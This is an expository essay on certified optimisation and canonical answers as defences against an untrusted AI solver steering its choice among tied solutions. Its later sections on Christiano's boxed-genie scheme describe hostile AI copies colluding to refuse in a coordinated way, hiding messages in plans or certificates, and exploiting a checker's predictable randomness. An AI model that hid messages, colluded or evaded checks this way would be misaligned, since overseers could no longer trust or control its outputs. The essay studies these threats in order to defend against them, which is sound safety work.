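Other researchers have connected VeriPB to more of the solving process. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) uses it to certify the simplification step that SCIP's own certificates leave out, though only for problems with yes-or-no variables. *PBLean* (2026) lets Lean check VeriPB proofs, including the symmetry steps. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) extends the method to problems with several objectives, but its certificates cover only one representative solution for each best possible trade-off,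 so the solver still chooses among solutions that achieve the same trade-off.

A proof still has a gap when people leave a symmetry argument out of it. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) acknowledges such a gap in its own work on finding the smallest possible programs, where a symmetry argument removes some candidates before the search begins and the certificate covers only the rest. The paper recommends logging the argument in VeriPB as the next step.

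### Who writes the rule?

One objection to canonical solutions is that they transfer the solver's influence to whoever writes the rule. In the tied case, writing 0 for depot A and 1 for depot B gives all 20 deliveries to A, while reversing the digits would give them all to B.

The order of the deliveries can matter just as much. Suppose the firm wants each depot to make exactly ten. There are 184,756 ways to do this, and the lexicographic rule gives the first ten deliveries on the list to A. Whoever orders the list can therefore choose any of these plans, or use the choice to send a 17.5-bit message. *On lexicographic approximations of integer programs* (2016) shows that, for the integer programs it studies, some order of the variables makes the lexicographic answer optimal, even though the lexicographic rule ignores the costs. The theorem doesn't identify that order, but it means that choosing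 the order can have as much effect as choosing the objective.

The firm therefore has to fix the rule and the order before the solver sees the problem. It could sort customers by account number, since nobody chose those numbers with today's deliveries in mind. The firm would lose this protection if it asked the same AI to translate its problem into variables and constraints, because the AI would then decide which variable comes first and which depot counts as 0.

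A rule can also be free of hidden influence and still be unfair. A solver that must always return the all-A plan cannot use it to send a message, but depot B never gets any work. In the electricity example with five tied schedules, a lexicographic rule would leave the same type 1 generator off every time. Under standard prices, its owner would miss out on $250 each time.

The firm can correct this without giving the choice back to the solver. It can swap the roles of A and B on alternate days, and a grid operator can start its list with a different generator each day, so that each of the five is off one day in five. Because the date is public, the solver can't use the rotation to send a message. But the order should depend on the day the firm set the problem, not the day the answer arrives, or the solver could withhold its answer until the rotation suited it. Alternatively, the firm can make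 fairness the second objective, asking for the most even split between the depots, and use lexicographic order only for the ties that remain.

A canonical solution may also be harmful, because the tie-breaking rule ignores everything outside the problem and tends to pick unusual solutions. A typical tied plan uses both depots, but the canonical plan depends entirely on the road from depot A. In the integer programs of *Canonical Truncation for Mixed-Integer and Combinatorial n-Fold Optimization*, the lexicographically smallest solutions have very few non-zero values in each block. This helps the algorithm, but in a real plan it could mean relying on a handful of suppliers.

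The defence is to improve the specification. If the firm is worried about the road, it can require at least five deliveries from each depot and run the stages again. The canonical plan then sends the first 15 deliveries from A and the last five from B. The solver has no more choice over this plan than over the first, so it cannot use the correction to introduce a different harm that it chooses.

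## When can a solver prove that no other answer qualifies?

A user needs no tie-breaking rule if only one answer qualifies. In a linear program, a solver can always prove that a unique optimum is unique, often with the certificate it must supply anyway. In problems made up of yes-or-no decisions, the proof can be too long to write down. When several answers qualify, the solver can at most prove that it returned the canonical one. Complexity theorists have found efficient ways to do this for some problems and strong evidence that none exist for others.

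### Reduced costs

When depot A charges 5 per delivery and depot B charges 6, the certificate gives each of the twenty deliveries a value of 5. B's reduced cost is the difference between its charge and this value, which is 1. Each delivery from B therefore adds 1 to the total cost. Without anything more from the solver, the same certificate proves that the all-A plan is the only optimum and that any plan costing at most 2 more uses B at most twice.

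The same reasoning applies to any linear program. If x is a feasible solution and y is the dual solution in the certificate, the cost of x exceeds the proved bound by

c·x − b·y = (c − Mᵀy)·x + y·(Mx − b).

Neither term on the right can be negative. The entries of c − Mᵀy are the reduced costs. If a variable has a positive reduced cost r and the solution is within ε of the bound, the variable can be at most ε/r. One certificate can therefore limit many variables, whereas the exposure test for depot B's business needed two further optimisations. But these limits may be looser than the test's, and the certificate gives no limit for a variable whose reduced cost is zero.

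A reduced cost of zero suggests a tie but doesn't prove one. Suppose both depots charge 5 for a delivery, but a contract gives it to depot A. The dual then has one value for the delivery and one for the contract. The values 5 and 0 prove that the cost is at least 5, so the plan is optimal, but they give B a reduced cost of zero and don't prove that the plan is unique. The values 3 and 2 prove the same bound and give B a reduced cost of 2. Any share for B would therefore raise the cost, so these values also prove that the plan is unique.

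*On the Uniqueness of the Optimal Solution in Linear Programming* (Szilágyi, 2006) shows that a certificate of the second kind exists whenever the optimum is unique. A constraint is tight if the solution meets it with equality. An optimal solution is unique exactly when it is a corner of the feasible region and some optimal dual solution puts a positive value on every tight constraint. (If the constraint is that a variable can't be negative, this value is the variable's reduced cost.) These conditions are sufficient because, by the formula above, any other solution with the same objective value would have to make all the same constraints tight, and only the corner itself does.

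Mangasarian published another test in 1979, which Mangasarian and Recht, in *Probability of Unique Integer Solution to a System of Linear Equations*, restate. The problem is to minimise h·x subject to Gx = g and Px ≥ q. A solution is unique if and only if no non-zero z satisfies

Gz = 0, P′z ≥ 0 and h·z ≤ 0,

where P′ contains the rows of P whose constraints are tight. Such a z is a direction in which we could move a little without breaking a constraint or paying more. If one exists, a short step along it leads to another optimum, and if another optimum exists, the line towards it is such a direction. When the depots charge the same, moving a fraction of a delivery from A to B is one.

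Searching for such a direction takes little work. *On the uniqueness of solutions to linear programs* (2002) describes a method that solves one extra linear program, whose optimal value is positive exactly when the original problem has alternative solutions, and produces one if any exist. *Solution Uniqueness of Convex Piecewise Affine Functions Based Optimization* (2017) extends tests of this kind to convex objectives made of linear pieces, such as a sum of absolute values. *Multiple Optimal Solutions in Linear Programming Models*, a working paper from the University of California, Davis, argued that thirty years of applied studies had neglected multiple optima, usually presenting only one solution and often recommending sweeping policy changes based on it.

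### Curved objectives

With continuous variables, a positive tolerance nearly always lets in infinitely many answers. But if the objective curves upwards in every direction, they all lie close together. A function f is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if, for all x and y,

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖².

Let x\* be the optimum over a convex feasible region. Moving from x\* towards another feasible point y can't reduce f at first, so ∇f(x\*)·(y − x\*) ≥ 0. Putting x = x\* in the definition then gives f(y) − f(x\*) ≥ (μ/2)‖y − x\*‖². If y is within ε of the optimal value, it follows that

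‖y − x\*‖ ≤ √(2ε/μ).

Suppose two depots share a tonne of goods, and the cost is a² + b², where a and b are their shares. Here μ = 2, and the best plan is half a tonne each. With a tolerance of 0.01, every acceptable plan lies within √0.01 = 0.1 of the best plan, so each share is between about 0.43 and 0.57. The solver can therefore shift at most about 7% of the goods to depot B. To make this range ten times narrower, the solver has to prove a gap a hundred times smaller.

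The solver can still send a message in the digits. If it writes the shares to six decimal places, it can choose among 141,421 plans, enough to encode 17 bits. Rounding to two decimal places leaves 15 plans, or 3.9 bits.

Rounding can remove the solver's choice if the gap is small enough. A proved gap of 0.000002 means that the true optimum is within 0.0014 of the answer. If the solver returns 0.5003 for depot A's share, a trusted program can confirm that every number within 0.0014 of it rounds to 0.50, so the optimum does too. Any other answer that passes this test must round to the same two digits, so the solver can't influence them. If the optimum lies near a rounding boundary, such as 0.505, the solver has to prove a smaller gap, and if it lies exactly on the boundary, no positive gap is small enough. Rounding can also break a constraint, and the trusted program then has to repair the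 answer by a fixed rule.

The user can add the curvature that a linear objective lacks. If the depots charge the same and can share deliveries, adding 0.01 times the sum of the squared shares makes an equal split the only optimum, with μ = 0.02. But Gurobi's default tolerance allows a gap of about 0.01 on a cost of 100, which gives a radius of 1. To reduce the radius to 0.1, the solver has to prove a gap of 0.0001, one millionth of the cost.

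### Excluding the answer

For yes-or-no decisions, the user can ask for a second answer and have the solver prove that there isn't one. A trusted program takes the original constraints, adds the highest cost the user would accept, and adds a condition that the new answer must differ from the old one. If the old answer is x̂, the condition is

Σ xⱼ (over all j with x̂ⱼ = 0) + Σ (1 − xⱼ) (over all j with x̂ⱼ = 1) ≥ 1.

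A proof that this enlarged problem has no solution is a uniqueness certificate. For the all-A plan, the condition requires at least one delivery from B, so no plan qualifies when B charges 6 and the cost limit is below 101.

The user can decide which differences count. If the plan also records which of two identical vans makes each delivery, the condition can mention only the depots. The proof then shows that every acceptable plan uses the same depots, however it assigns the vans. If a few answers qualify, the solver can list them all, and the program can exclude each one. A proof that no other answer qualifies then shows that the list is complete, and the user can choose from it.

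The program must add the exclusion condition before the solver simplifies the problem. Solvers often discard tied plans to save work. If the solver did this first, the exclusion condition would remove the only tied plan left, and the solver could wrongly conclude that this plan was the unique optimum.

The certificate formats that cover optimality can also express proofs of uniqueness, but these proofs may be enormous because they have to rule out every other candidate. Disproving uniqueness takes only one other answer. Mangasarian and Recht note that even when the solution is known, deciding whether it is unique is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

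Suppose a puzzle may or may not have a solution, and the solver can either solve it or answer "none", which always qualifies. To prove that no other answer qualifies, the solver has to prove that the puzzle has no solution. Most complexity theorists believe that for some unsolvable puzzles, no proof system has a short proof of this.

The length of a proof also depends on the steps it may use. Suppose both depots charge 5, each delivery fills two pallets, and depot B must ship either nothing or exactly 21 pallets. Because 21 is odd, only the all-A plan is possible. Suppose also that the solver can only split the problem into cases, fixing one delivery at a time. Once it assumes that B ships something, the linear relaxation allows 10.5 deliveries from B, so the solver can close a case only after assigning 11 deliveries to B or 10 to A. It must close 352,716 cases, or 269 billion with 40 deliveries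 and 41 pallets. A proof that may round needs only a few lines, because a whole number that is at most 10.5 is at most 10, and one that is at least 10.5 is at least 11.

### A cheap test that sometimes works

A solver can sometimes avoid the search by proving a stronger result, that its answer is unique even when fractions are allowed. The answer is then also unique among whole-number answers. Mangasarian and Ferris (2009), in *Uniqueness of Integer Solution of Linear Equations*, apply this to systems of equations in which every unknown is 1 or −1. Given a solution, they solve one linear program to check whether it is possible to move from that solution towards another that satisfies the equations with every unknown between −1 and 1. If the program's maximum is zero, no other such solution exists, so the original is unique.

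The test can fail to certify an answer even when it is unique. The equation 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ = 2 has only one solution whose entries are all 1 or −1, namely (1, −1, −1). But the point (−1/3, 1, −1) also satisfies the equation, so the linear program has a maximum of 7/3 and the test is inconclusive. On 15 random problems with up to 2,000 unknowns, the test certified the answer in all ten that had at least half as many equations as unknowns. It was inconclusive in the other five, which had 30% as many equations as unknowns.

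Mangasarian and Recht explain this pattern for a broad class of random problems. With m equations and n unknowns, a closely related test is as likely to succeed as n − 1 tosses of a fair coin are to give fewer than m heads. With 100 unknowns, the probability is about 98% for 60 equations and 2% for 40.

The quick proof stops working below the threshold, but answers may still be unique well below it. In the second paper's experiments, the coefficients came from a normal distribution, so two different answers had zero probability of satisfying the same equations, however few equations there were. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether an answer is unique, and a user should ask for the full exclusion proof if the answer matters.

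### Forcing the canonical answer

If several answers qualify, the solver has to prove that it followed the user's rule. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden study how far this is possible in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2017), where the checker can also make random choices and ask the solver questions. The checker must run in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The solver may have unlimited computing power.

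A problem has a pseudo-deterministic proof if we can assign each solvable instance x a canonical solution s(x) so that three conditions hold:

- An honest solver can make the checker output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
- Whatever a dishonest solver does, the checker outputs s(x) or rejects with probability at least 2/3.
- If x has no solution, the checker rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the solver does.

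The figure 2/3 is a convention. The checker can repeat the protocol and accept an answer only if it comes up in most runs, which makes the chance of error as small as the user likes. A dishonest solver can then only give the canonical answer or refuse to answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a use that closely resembles the problem of an untrusted AI. Some encryption systems rely on public numbers that a central authority chooses for everyone, and a dishonest authority could choose numbers with a weakness only it knows. If the authority has to prove that its numbers are the canonical ones, nobody needs to worry about why it chose them. The researchers leave finding a specific system for which this works as an open problem.

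### Matching two networks

Their main positive example is graph isomorphism. The solver receives two networks with different labels and has to match their points so that connected points correspond to connected points. A symmetric network allows many matchings. Two squares can be matched in eight ways, because the first corner can go to any of four places and the next corner to either of two neighbours. The canonical matching is the lexicographically first one, which sends point 1 of the first network to the lowest-numbered point possible, then point 2 to the lowest possible given that choice, and so on.

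The checker can easily confirm that a matching is valid. The solver also has to prove that no point could have been matched to a lower-numbered one. Suppose the solver claims that, with point 1 already matched, point 2 can't be matched to point 5. The checker marks points 1 and 2 in the first network, and point 1's partner and point 5 in the second. It secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the networks, shuffles the labels of the unmarked points and asks the solver which network it started from.

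A powerful solver can always tell the marked networks apart if the claim is true, because their structures differ. If the claim is false, the two shuffled networks look alike, so the solver can only guess, and it has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering 20 such questions correctly. The checker can ask all the questions at once, so the number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the network.

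An AI can therefore prove that its choice is canonical without writing out a long proof, and an honest AI only needs to be able to solve graph isomorphism problems. But the checker has to keep its coin tosses secret, because an AI that could read the checker's memory or predict its random numbers could answer every question correctly and pass off any valid matching as the canonical one.

### Why a few rounds are probably not enough for hard problems

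Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that protocols of this kind are unlikely to exist for NP-complete problems, which are the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. If any NP-complete problem had such a protocol with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes of increasingly hard problems, and most complexity theorists believe it has infinitely many distinct levels.

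The proof uses the canonical choice to define a tournament between solvable instances. For any two solvable instances, x and y, the problem of finding a solution to either one can be translated into the original NP-complete problem, so the protocol would pick one canonical solution to it. If that solution solves x, x wins, and otherwise y wins.

On average, an instance loses to half of the others, so some instance must lose to at least half. We can put that instance on a list, set aside the instances that beat it, and repeat with the rest. There are at most 2ⁿ instances of n bits, and each round removes at least half of those remaining, so after about n rounds every solvable instance is either on the list or beats an instance on it.

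The list would provide a short proof that an instance x has no solution. The proof only has to show that x isn't on the list and loses to every instance that is. An unsolvable x always loses, because no solution to the combined question can belong to it, while a solvable x that isn't on the list wins at least once. The argument needs a canonical choice, since a solver that could return either solution could make a solvable x lose to any solvable opponent. Short proofs of this kind for every unsolvable instance, with one list for each size, would make the hierarchy collapse.

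The theorem covers every possible rule, so replacing lexicographic order with another rule doesn't avoid it. But it concerns the worst cases of a family of problems, and a particular delivery problem may still have a short proof. The theorem matters most to a user who would otherwise accept any plan within a fixed budget, because a checker can confirm that a plan costs at most 102 by adding up its costs. A user who insists on the exact optimum of an integer program may already need a very long certificate.

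### Many rounds and a very powerful solver

If the number of rounds can grow with the problem, a solver can in principle always prove that it gave the canonical answer. It uses the sum-check protocol to show that there are no earlier solutions. The checker first writes the conditions as a polynomial p that equals 1 for every earlier solution and 0 for every other combination of yes-or-no decisions. The solver then has to prove that p adds up to 0 over all combinations.

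The solver and checker handle one variable per round. The solver sends a polynomial g(t), which should equal the sum of p over the other remaining variables when the current one is set to t. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, then picks a random number r. It fixes the current variable at r and uses g(r) as the new claimed total. After the last round, every variable has a fixed value, and the checker evaluates p itself.

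Suppose there are two variables and p = x₁x₂, so one earlier solution exists, but a dishonest solver claims that the total is 0. The true g(t) is t, which gives a total of 1, so the solver has to send something else, such as g(t) = 0. The checker picks 5, and the solver has to defend a total of 0 when the true total is 5. The solver sends 0 again, the checker picks 3, and the claim becomes p(5, 3) = 0. The checker computes p(5, 3) = 15 and rejects.

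A false claim passes only if one of the random numbers is a point where the solver's false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the checker does its arithmetic modulo a prime q, the chance that a false claim passes over n rounds is therefore at most nd/q. With 20 variables, degree 50 and a prime near 10¹⁸, that is about 10⁻¹⁵. The prime must also be larger than the number of combinations, or a large count could equal zero modulo q.

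This proof is hard to produce because the honest solver generally has to add up p over every combination, which means about a million terms for 20 deliveries and 10³⁰ for 100. Goldwasser and colleagues place the solver's task in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. No real AI system can do that much computation, so a user who demanded this proof for a large problem would usually get nothing, even from an honest solver.

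### Canonical answers to easier problems

For some problems, the user can find a canonical answer without the solver. To find the lexicographically first shortest route on a map, a trusted program can work out each junction's distance from the destination, then repeatedly choose the first neighbouring junction that is one step closer. A solver is more useful when the user can check an answer but the problem is too large for them to solve.

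In *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020) look for protocols in which the solver's work is also realistic and the checker does much less work than the best known algorithm for finding any solution. For linear programs, they change the objective slightly so that the lexicographically greatest optimum becomes the only one, much as small penalties did for the delivery plans. The solver then supplies one ordinary dual certificate. For a problem with d variables and constraints, checking it takes about d² steps, compared with about d^2.37 for the best known solving method. Ignoring constant factors, checking is about 30 times faster when d = 10,000.

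The user can therefore get a canonical answer to any linear program, provided that the checker uses exact arithmetic. The changes to the objective are tiny because they have to be small enough for every possible linear program. For the 20 deliveries, with a variable for each depot's share of each delivery, writing the smallest change would take more than 7,000 binary places.

In 3-SUM, another example, the solver gets three lists of n numbers and must find one number from each so that the three add up to zero. The best known methods take about n² steps, and the canonical answer is the first such triple in lexicographic order. The solver uses remainders to prove that no earlier triple works. Take the lists {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {−10, 3}, which give eight triples. The solver names the prime 7 and claims that only one triple, 1 + 2 − 10 = −7, has a sum divisible by 7. Zero is divisible by 7, so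 this is the only triple that could add up to zero. Its sum is −7, so no triple works.

For long lists, the checker can use the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for combining lists quickly, to count the triples whose sum is divisible by the prime without going through them all. If the count matches the number of triples the solver listed, the solver's list is complete, and the checker only has to confirm that none of the sums is zero. The whole check takes about n^1.5 steps, which is roughly a billion instead of a trillion when each list has a million numbers.

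Goemans and colleagues show that this approach works for any problem in which the solver can efficiently prove, for each part of the answer, that no earlier choice was possible. In all their examples, proving that the answer is canonical adds little to the honest solver's work. It is not yet known whether this is true in general.

Each 3-SUM instance has only one correct answer, but many certificates can prove it, because more than half of the first n^1.5 primes would work in the proof. With a million numbers in each list, a dishonest solver could hide about 29 bits in its choice of prime, so the user still has to discard the certificate after checking it.

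## Can a canonical answer be extracted one yes-or-no question at a time?

A user can extract a canonical answer from an untrusted solver by asking yes-or-no questions, so that the solver never writes the answer itself. This works only if every "no" is true. Paul Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, proposed using rewards and punishments to ensure this. He later wrote that the scheme doesn't work, after other contributors argued that copies of a hostile AI might refuse to answer as part of a joint plan. In many optimisation problems, however, the solver can prove its "no", so the user doesn't have to rely on its motives.

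### The protocol

Christiano imagines a "genie", an AI far more intelligent than any human, that is hostile to humanity and locked in a box. The user can destroy the genie or release it somewhere it can't affect our world, and can make as many new genies as necessary. The genie wants to avoid destruction even more than it wants to harm us.

Suppose the user wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The genie hands its proof to a filter, which plays the part of the checker. If the filter passed on any valid proof, the genie could choose one that also contained a threat or a piece of manipulation. The filter therefore keeps the proof to itself and reports only "yes" if it was valid and "no" otherwise. The user then spells out a proof as follows:

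1. Ask a genie for a proof one bit long. Release it if the filter reports "yes" and destroy it if the filter reports "no". Ask a fresh copy for a proof two bits long, and continue until a copy succeeds.
2. Ask another copy for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If it fails, ask for one that begins with 1.
3. Keep the first bit and find the second in the same way, then the third, until every bit is known.

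The user gets the shortest proof the copies could find, or the first in lexicographic order if they found several of that length. The method relies on a standard result in complexity theory. As Bellare and Goldwasser note in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, anyone who can decide whether solutions exist for satisfiability or another NP-complete problem can also find one efficiently.

The filter always reports after a fixed period, say ten minutes, so that the timing carries no information. Christiano estimates that the search takes two questions per bit, roughly one to find the length and one to find the contents. A proof of ten million bits would therefore take 20 million questions, or about 380 years at ten minutes each.

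Christiano also claims that the number of questions need only grow with the logarithm of the proof's length, so about 80 would be enough for a proof of a trillion bits. The user can find the length with 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, because 2^40 is about a trillion. Another 40 determine how many random conditions the user has to add to leave only one proof. These conditions are similar to those in *How to safely use an optimizer*. The filter can then release the whole proof. The 80 questions would take about 13 hours, but the result is a randomly selected proof, not the lexicographically first one.

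A copy can't obtain a "yes" without a valid proof, so it can lie only by withholding a proof it could have supplied. The user destroys every copy that gets a "no", including those with an impossible task, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis in one bit, and so never has to work out which copies lied. A copy that cares most about its own survival will therefore always supply a proof if it can.

### Twenty deliveries, one question at a time

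The tied delivery plans from earlier can be written as 20-bit strings, with 0 for depot A and 1 for depot B. Because the length is fixed, the user doesn't have to search for it. The first question asks for any plan that costs at most 100. Each of the next 20 asks for such a plan with one more delivery fixed at A. Honest copies always succeed, so after 21 "yes" reports the user has the all-A plan. The user can be certain it is canonical, whether or not the copies were honest, because the filter has checked it and no string comes before twenty zeros.

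Suppose the copies favour depot B. The copy asked for a plan with delivery 1 from A submits nothing, the filter reports "no", and the user writes down a 1. If the next 19 copies do the same, the user gets the all-B plan, which passes the final check because it costs 100. All twenty copies accept destruction to produce this result. Sending a random 20-bit message instead would require about ten copies to refuse.

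Twenty "no" reports would look strange here, because anyone can see that depot A could make the deliveries. But suppose, as before, that a contract entitles depot B to at least three. Honest copies then produce exactly three "no" reports, for deliveries 18, 19 and 20. Copies that steered the user toward giving B deliveries 1, 2 and 3 instead would also produce exactly three. Without changing the number of "no" reports, the copies could steer the user to any of the 1,140 plans in which B makes three deliveries, which is enough to convey 10.2 bits.

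The filter can catch copies that lie without a shared target. If one copy submits a plan with delivery 1 from A and the next claims it can't find one, the filter already has the first copy's plan as evidence that one exists. Copies that have settled on a target can avoid this by always submitting either the same plan or nothing.

### Three objections

The commenter apophenia pointed out that a genie can prove a "yes" by supplying a solution, but no known method gives a short proof of every "no", so the genie can send information by choosing when to fail. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by assuming that their imaginary oracles answer "instantly, and correctly", as Quanta Magazine's *Why Computer Scientists Consult Oracles* (2025) explains. The method of spelling out a solution keeps its guarantee only under that assumption.

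Another commenter, jsteinhardt, described how the copies could exploit this. They could all aim for the lexicographically first proof that contains some harmful message to humanity, and refuse whenever an honest answer would lead the user to an earlier proof. If the harmful proof were 1,000 bits longer than the shortest proof, 1,000 copies would have to refuse during the slow search for the length. The faster search, by repeated halving, would reduce that number to at most 40. As remedies, jsteinhardt suggested giving the copies conflicting goals or asking only questions with unique answers.

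Vladimir Nesov objected that the user has no proof that the final answer is the shortest, which gives the genies "lots of control over which answer gets picked". Oscar_Cunningham suggested having a single genie supply a solution and a proof that none is shorter. The filter would check both and release only the solution.

Christiano replied that the genie is intelligent but not omniscient. He thought a hundred smart people working for a hundred years could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but doubted they could find the shortest proof, let alone prove it was the shortest. Jonathan_Graehl pointed out that one can always decide whether a proof is the shortest by checking every shorter string, but that this becomes impractical beyond about 2^70 strings. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would surely be far longer than 70 bits.

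Christiano therefore asked only for the shortest proof the genie could find. This standard depends on the genie's ability, which the user can't measure. The user also can't tell a copy that refuses from one that isn't clever enough.

### Would the copies refuse together?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in the comments that genies could cooperate without any contact. Each could work out that the others were in a similar position, identify an obvious common plan and expect the others to follow it. They wouldn't need the same goals as long as each did better by cooperating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a mathematical model of a related idea, that an agent's cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too.

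The commenter nshepperd gave an example in which the genies want paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. They could accept only a proof that would lead someone to build a free AI that makes some of each. Each genie would get less than if it ruled the world alone, but perhaps enough to make up for its punishment.

Christiano answered that his scheme didn't depend on keeping the genies apart and that he could even let them confer freely. A copy that refuses suffers the worst possible fate, and nothing later copies do can make up for it. The commenter jimrandomh put this in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Here each copy cares first about its own release, so it would rather everyone answered honestly than everyone refused, and the copies have no reason to agree to refuse together.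 A later essay, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, supports this part of the reply by arguing that a paperclip-maximising AI cooperates with similar agents only because it gets more paperclips that way.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether a takeover is worth anything to a copy that the user has punished. Even jimrandomh thought it probably would be, since an AI that controlled the world might find a way to undo the punishment. Christiano had anticipated a version of this problem, and wanted an AI that cares only about whether someone presses its reward button before its punishment button. Nothing that happened after the first press could then make up for the punishment. Yudkowsky replied that a person who could give an AI a stable goal like this would already have solved the different and difficult problem of keeping the goal intact while the AI modifies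 itself.

In April 2012 Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he still believed the copies would answer honestly, and pointed to his own post, *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In that post, a paperclip maximiser learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, which means it controls a universe that could hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, a staple maximiser would have controlled a universe that could hold 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have gained by agreeing to swap control. Dai leaves open whether the paperclip maximiser should honour that agreement now that it knows the digit.

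The copies face a similar choice, because a copy doesn't know whether it can succeed until it has found a proof. Suppose release is worth r to a copy, and a takeover is worth t, even to a copy the user has destroyed. A copy that already holds a proof gains by refusing only if t > r. A copy that has yet to search, and has a probability p of success, expects p × r from honesty, so it would commit to the joint plan if t > p × r. If p is one in a thousand, a takeover only has to be worth more than a thousandth as much as release. If t is zero, as Christiano wanted, neither condition can hold.

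Christiano nevertheless replied to Dai that "This scheme doesn't work". A note he added to the post uses Newcomb's problem to explain the difficulty. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected you to take that box and leave a smaller prize beside it. Taking both always adds the smaller prize to whatever the closed box contains, but people who take only the closed box end up richer. Christiano rejects the argument for taking both, and his argument for honesty has the same form. He also could not prove what a rational agent would do. For instance, an AI that wanted its reward might still refuse because it suspected that it was in a simulation, and that the real button would be pressed only if the simulated AI held back.

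A second note says the scheme doesn't work at all. It refers readers to Dai's comment and to one by cousin_it, who had warned that a boxed AI might reason about the worlds outside its box and conspire with other AIs there. Christiano kept working on the underlying problem. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, about a meeting in September 2013, describes a series of attempts at a variant of Dai's puzzle, most of them by Christiano and the notes' author.

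None of this shows that real AI systems would sacrifice themselves for one another. But a user can rely on the scheme only after establishing that a punished copy would place no value on a takeover, and a user who knew that much about the solver's aims would have less reason to distrust it.

### When a "no" comes with a proof

In certified optimisation, the filter can require evidence for both answers. It returns "yes" if it receives a plan that meets the conditions, "no" if it receives a proof that no such plan exists, and "no answer" if it receives neither. In the contract example, a copy can't get a "no" for delivery 1, because it would have to prove the false claim that A can't make that delivery. The same claim is true for delivery 18, so a copy can prove it and get a "no".

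The copies can still refuse together and leave the user without an answer, but they can't change which answer the user gets. If the user stops at "no answer" instead of writing down a 1, the result no longer depends on incentives. The user then doesn't need separate copies or one-bit questions. One solver can return the canonical plan with all its proofs, as in the staged procedure for lexicographic order, and the checker can release only the plan.

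Whether this is practical depends on the problem:

| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does a linear program have a solution within the budget? | The solution | One multiplier per constraint |
| Does an integer program with bounded variables have one? | The solution | Always exists, but can be extremely long |
| Can two networks be matched with certain points fixed? | The matching | A few rounds of secret random tests, if the solver is powerful enough |
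| Does a theorem have a proof of at most n bits? | The proof | In general, no practical method once n is large |

Christiano's example belongs in the last row, so certificates don't help with the use he had in mind. They help most with the scheduling and routing problems for which solvers can already prove optimality.

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong's *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* publicised a contest for safe questions to put to boxed AIs. One participant suggested accepting only the shortest proof. The AI would prove to a simple checker that its proof was the shortest, and people would never see this second proof. Oscar_Cunningham had suggested much the same to Christiano nine years earlier, and it is still hard to prove that no shorter proof exists. Another participant asked whether requiring the shortest proof would rule out hidden messages. It wouldn't if several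 proofs tied for shortest. All 1,048,576 tied delivery plans are 20 bits long, so a rule that accepts only the shortest would exclude none of them.

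## Does choosing at random take the choice away from the solver?

A random draw can take the choice away from the solver, but only if the user makes the draw and can check that the solver followed it. If the acceptable plans are few enough to list, the user can draw one directly. Otherwise, the user can draw random weights, which nearly always leave a single best plan, or a random condition that most plans fail. A random condition is easier for the solver than random weights because it doesn't require finding an exact optimum, but it also leaves the solver more choice.

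### Who makes the draw

Asking the solver to pick at random does not prove that it did. A fair lottery would return each of the tied delivery plans with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so the all-B plan is as likely as any other. A long record of plans can expose a careless solver, but not one that encrypts a message in its choices, because the encrypted message looks just like the results of a lottery.

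The user's own random numbers help only if they are drawn late enough. Suppose the solver lists the tied plans and the firm picks number 700,000. A solver that knew the number in advance could put its favourite plan in that position. The firm can prevent this by sorting the list by a fixed rule or by drawing the number after the list arrives. Random weights and conditions have a similar weakness if the solver helps to formulate the problem, because it could shape the problem to suit numbers it had predicted. The firm should therefore settle on the solver and the problem first, then draw the numbers from a source that the solver can neither predict nor influence.

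The firm also has to keep its first draw. If it redraws whenever the solver fails to answer, the solver can reject draws by withholding its answer. Nine redraws give the solver ten chances at a plan it prefers.

Some problems are symmetrical enough that the firm can randomise after the solver has answered. In the tied case, a trusted program can toss a coin for each delivery and move it to the other depot on heads. The cost is still 100, and every plan is equally likely, whatever the solver returned. In the electricity example with five tied schedules, the program can shuffle the five type 1 generators. But few real problems allow this, since two depots rarely charge the same for every customer.

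### Drawing from a list

When depot B charges 6 and the tolerance is 2%, only 211 plans pass, so the firm can draw one at random from a list that the solver has proved complete. If two of the 211 are dangerous, the firm has a 2 in 211 chance of drawing a dangerous one, and the solver can't change that.

Listing every optimal solution soon becomes impractical as their number grows. Demeulemeester and colleagues know of no general way to give every optimal solution of an integer program the same chance without counting them all. In their tests on kidney exchanges with 70 patient–donor pairs, finding one optimal solution took 0.03 seconds on average. Collecting solutions for an equal draw took 116 seconds, even though they stopped at 1,000.

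Giving every solution an equal chance can also be unfair to the people involved. In the school example, the twins appear in three of the four optimal selections, so an equal draw admits them 75% of the time and each single student 50% of the time. In 30 of the 50 largest kidney exchange problems, the worst-off patient's chance under an equal draw was less than 5% of what the best lottery for worst-off patients would have given.

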